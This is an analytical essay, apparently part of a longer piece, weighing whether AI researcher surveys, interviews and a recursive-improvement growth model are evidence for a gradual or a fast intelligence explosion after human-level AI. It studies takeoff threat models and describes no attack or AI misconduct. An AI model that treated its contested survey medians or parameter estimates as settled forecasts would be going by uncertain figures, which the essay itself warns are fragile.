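These surveys are evidence for a gradual takeoff only if AI researchers' opinions are some guide to how takeoff will go. Proponents of a fast takeoff doubted this, but they wrote little about the takeoff answers themselves. Most of their criticism concerns forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote

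Bostrom helped run one of the surveys but disagreed with its result. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he reported the median answers on takeoff and said he gave a higher probability than the respondents did to superintelligence arriving "relatively soon" after human-level AI, leaving his reasons to later chapters. He also warned against reading too much into such surveys because of small samples, selection biases and, "above all", the unreliability of the opinions themselves.

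Bostrom also thought the experts' dates for HLMI left too little room for a late arrival, so he wasn't just discounting answers he disliked. He expected HLMI later than they did and a faster takeoff once it came. He still drew what he called a weak conclusion from the survey: HLMI had a fair chance of arriving by mid-century, it might lead to superintelligence "fairly soon thereafter", and the topic deserved a closer look. A gradualist could object that this conclusion uses the high thirty-year figure and ignores the low two-year one.

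Yudkowsky (2017) was much harsher, but his target in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* was people who say that human-level AI is decades away and that work on its safety can therefore wait. He cited the 2016 ESPAI only for its forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, although the paper he cited also reported the two-year takeoff medians.

His essay even contains a reason to treat takeoff questions differently from timing questions. He wrote that confident predictions of timing rarely work more than a year or two ahead, but that one can sometimes say "useful conditional things about the consequences" of a breakthrough, whenever it comes. The takeoff questions are conditional in this way, since they ask people to suppose that HLMI exists and say what would follow.

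In the comments under the essay, a reader complained that Yudkowsky and his allies assume AI will pass human ability very quickly. Another commenter replied that they argue for this separately, and pointed to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the debate with Hanson and Bostrom's book. That case does not depend on polls, so its supporters did not need to address the survey results. Their objections to researchers' date forecasts might still apply to the takeoff answers, but each objection has to be checked separately.

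### Answers that change with the wording

Yudkowsky's main evidence from the survey was a contradiction between two sets of answers. Respondents in 2016 gave even odds that machines would do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers within 44 years. A separate random group, asked when "all occupations" would be fully automatable, gave even odds of that happening within 121 years. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the second event should come no later than the first. Yudkowsky concluded that people were giving estimates they could not really make, guided by a sense of what is respectable to say.

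The gap persisted in the 2023 round, when Grace and colleagues found even odds that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

The 2016 answers about AI research are just as hard to reconcile. Grace and colleagues broke them down by where respondents had been undergraduates:

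| Years from 2016 to even odds | Every task (HLMI) | Job of AI researcher | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia | 30 | 109 | 104 |
| Studied in North America | 74 | 124 | 169 |

Both groups' answers put the automation of AI research at least fifty years after machines can do every task. The Asian group's answers also have the last job being automated five years before the AI researcher's, though a difference that small could be noise.

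In his Slate Star Codex post on the survey, Scott Alexander saw a problem with reading a theory of takeoff into the answers. If automated AI research set off an intelligence explosion, the remaining jobs should be automated soon after. Yet respondents put full automation about forty years after the automation of AI research. Either they didn't believe in the feedback loop or they weren't thinking about it when they answered.

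Part of the gap may come from the survey's design rather than from careless answers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the second group was first asked about a series of increasingly difficult jobs, and may have placed each one later than the last to be consistent. The survey did ask this group to date four occupations, then to name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, and only then to give a date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues add that only the HLMI question told people to assume no major disruption to science, and that some respondents may have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines. The commenter still took the gap as strong evidence that respondents hadn't thought about the question for even five minutes beforehand.

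This matters for takeoff because the ESPAI questions measure time from HLMI. If respondents think of events seventy years apart when they read "every task" and "all occupations", it is unclear which event they pictured as the starting point. Someone who imagined a world where every job had already been automated would have more reason to expect superintelligence soon afterwards. Researchers could test this by asking the takeoff questions again with full automation of labour as the starting point.

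A gradualist can reply that changes of wording have affected the takeoff answers less than the predicted dates. The most-cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom and the first ESPAI respondents gave similar probabilities of superintelligence, despite different definitions of both HLMI and superintelligence. The longer time limit could also explain much of the gap between the speed-up question and the argument question. A change of wording would have to raise the median from 10% or 20% to above 50% to overturn the two-year results. The surveys show no effect that large on these questions, though nobody has tested thoroughly for one.

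### Building AI and forecasting it

Proponents of fast takeoff also argued that building AI doesn't make people good at predicting it. Bostrom wrote that AI researchers had a weak record of predicting both how fast their field would advance and what form the advances would take. Yudkowsky cited older predictions by Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi. Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

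Yudkowsky argued that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed team is ready, so what the average researcher knows is a poor guide to its date. He also described a conference panel of well-known AI scientists, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

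The dates that ESPAI respondents give have also changed a lot between surveys. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and respondents gave a 50% chance of this within about 43 years, or by around 2059. In the 2023 round the figure was 22 years, or around 2045, which is about 14 years sooner.

Those forecasts are about when milestones will be reached, whereas the takeoff questions are about how quickly superintelligence would follow HLMI. A researcher could misjudge the date of a mathematical breakthrough by decades and still be right that the step from HLMI to superintelligence takes ten years. Such an error would count against the takeoff answers only if both came from the same habit, such as assuming that progress will continue at its familiar pace. That is possible, but the surveys did not test it.

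Researchers have also expected progress too soon. Bostrom thought their more typical mistake was to underestimate how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world. In 2016, respondents gave even odds that in less than six years a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee. In 2023, respondents still placed that milestone in the coming decade. Errors in both directions are a reason for less confidence in the takeoff medians, but they don't show that the true figures are higher.

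In their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues write that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among the participants, and that the framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of even the aggregate answers. They argue, however, that an average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when the individual guesses are not. Averaging helps if people err in different directions, but not if most of them share a mistake, such as misreading the question in the same way.

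In 2017 Grace and colleagues had offered a second defence, that progress in many technologies has been "impressively regular" over the long run and experts could use such regularities in their predictions. This is a reasonable basis for forecasting the next ten years of AI but a weak one for forecasting takeoff, because an intelligence explosion would break the trend, and skill at extending a trend doesn't enable anyone to predict when it will end.

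But proponents of fast takeoff have no better record of predicting one, since nobody has seen a takeoff. Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed team applies to outside theorists as much as to the average conference author. If it is a reason to disregard researchers' opinions, it is also a reason to disregard his and Bostrom's opinions and consider only their arguments.

### How much thought went into the answers

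Perhaps most respondents had never studied the case for an intelligence explosion. The surveys contain only indirect evidence on this. In a 2016 questionnaire that took about 12 minutes, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI would be developed. Of those who answered, 33% said "very little" or "a little", 28% "a moderate amount", and 39% "a lot" or "a great deal". Most had therefore given the timing at least moderate thought, but they could have done so without considering what would happen after HLMI arrived, and they were not asked how much they had thought about that.

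The takeoff medians were stable from 2016 to 2023, which is some evidence that respondents were not purely guessing. But a shared first impression could be just as stable as a shared judgement. People who had never considered the matter might well choose 10% or 20% for anything that sounds dramatic and sudden.

Asking only those who know the argument well would create a different problem. People who find the idea of an intelligence explosion convincing are more likely to spend years on it than those who find it silly, who tend to stop after one article. In the Müller–Bostrom survey, participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave much higher thirty-year probabilities than the other groups. In the 2023 ESPAI, people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities of catastrophe. Either greater understanding or self-selection would explain this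 pattern.

It is also inconsistent to cite the same respondents on human extinction but ignore them on takeoff. Their median extinction estimates, 5% or 10% depending on the question, come from the same kind of sample and are open to the same doubts about framing. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

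The survey's 5% estimate of extinction risk needn't be accurate to justify precautions, because a true figure of 2% or 15% would justify them too. This may be why some people rely on the extinction answers but discount the takeoff answers. But a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI would justify precautions for the same reason. Anyone who uses the extinction answers this way should also accept the takeoff answers as evidence that most researchers think a sudden jump is unlikely but not negligible.

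### Interviews with researchers who knew the argument

A long interview can show whether someone has thought about an argument, which a tick-box survey cannot. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report on 25 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, from August and September 2025 in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182 people. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were in academia, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

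Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But people can call something a severe risk without expecting it to happen, and 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit. One researcher at a frontier company thought progress would be "much more gradual" than the usual all-or-nothing picture.

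Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the AI companies. Company researchers attributed this to academics being out of touch with the fastest progress and to the risk of losing funding if they discussed such scenarios. A doctoral student agreed that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Several people at the companies also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs.

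All of these explanations could be true at once, so it is hard to choose one group as the real experts. The company researchers see more of the current evidence, but they have chosen to work where people take the idea seriously, and they may have money at stake.

The study can't show how common any of these views are. Field and colleagues found their participants through papers on the subject, relevant workshops and personal recommendations, and 86% of those invited did not take part. They deliberately looked for people who disagreed, so the proportions depend partly on whom they chose. The study does count against one form of the third objection, that researchers would agree on a fast takeoff if they studied the argument, because the participants had mostly thought about it and still disagreed.

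### Evidence from the automation of AI research

AI now does part of the work of AI research, so researchers can look directly for signs of a feedback loop. There was almost nothing to measure when Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence for a feedback loop driven by software alone, with a roughly fixed stock of computer chips.

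Their model has two opposing forces. Better software makes the automated research workforce larger or more capable, which speeds up progress. But new ideas get harder to find, which slows it down. If *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour, then

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Everything then depends on the ratio *r* = λ/β, the "returns to research effort". Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below.

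Other researchers had estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

This result is very sensitive to *r*. By the same formula, with β unchanged, an *r* of 1.1 would stretch the 17 months to about five years, which is the limit in ESPAI's argument question. An *r* of 1.1 lies within the 90% intervals for all three subfields, and two of the intervals also include values below 1, which would mean no explosion. Chan and colleagues warn that the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing fast, which may have made *r* look too high. Leaving out improvements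 made after a model's initial training could have made it look too low. They also say that a software-driven explosion appears impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

The calculation also starts at full automation of AI research rather than at HLMI, and it concerns progress in AI rather than in technology generally, so it can't show that respondents to the speed-up question were wrong. But readers of the argument question can check the calculation instead of relying only on their intuition.

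Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work done by AI on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Google reports using AI to some degree in almost all its coding, technical design and work on research ideas. Chan and colleagues judge that the resulting productivity gains are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

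Automating a large share of the work can produce only a small speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do at least 90% of it. Gradualists and proponents of fast takeoff can therefore both accept Anthropic's figures, because they disagree about what happens when AI does nearly all of the research.
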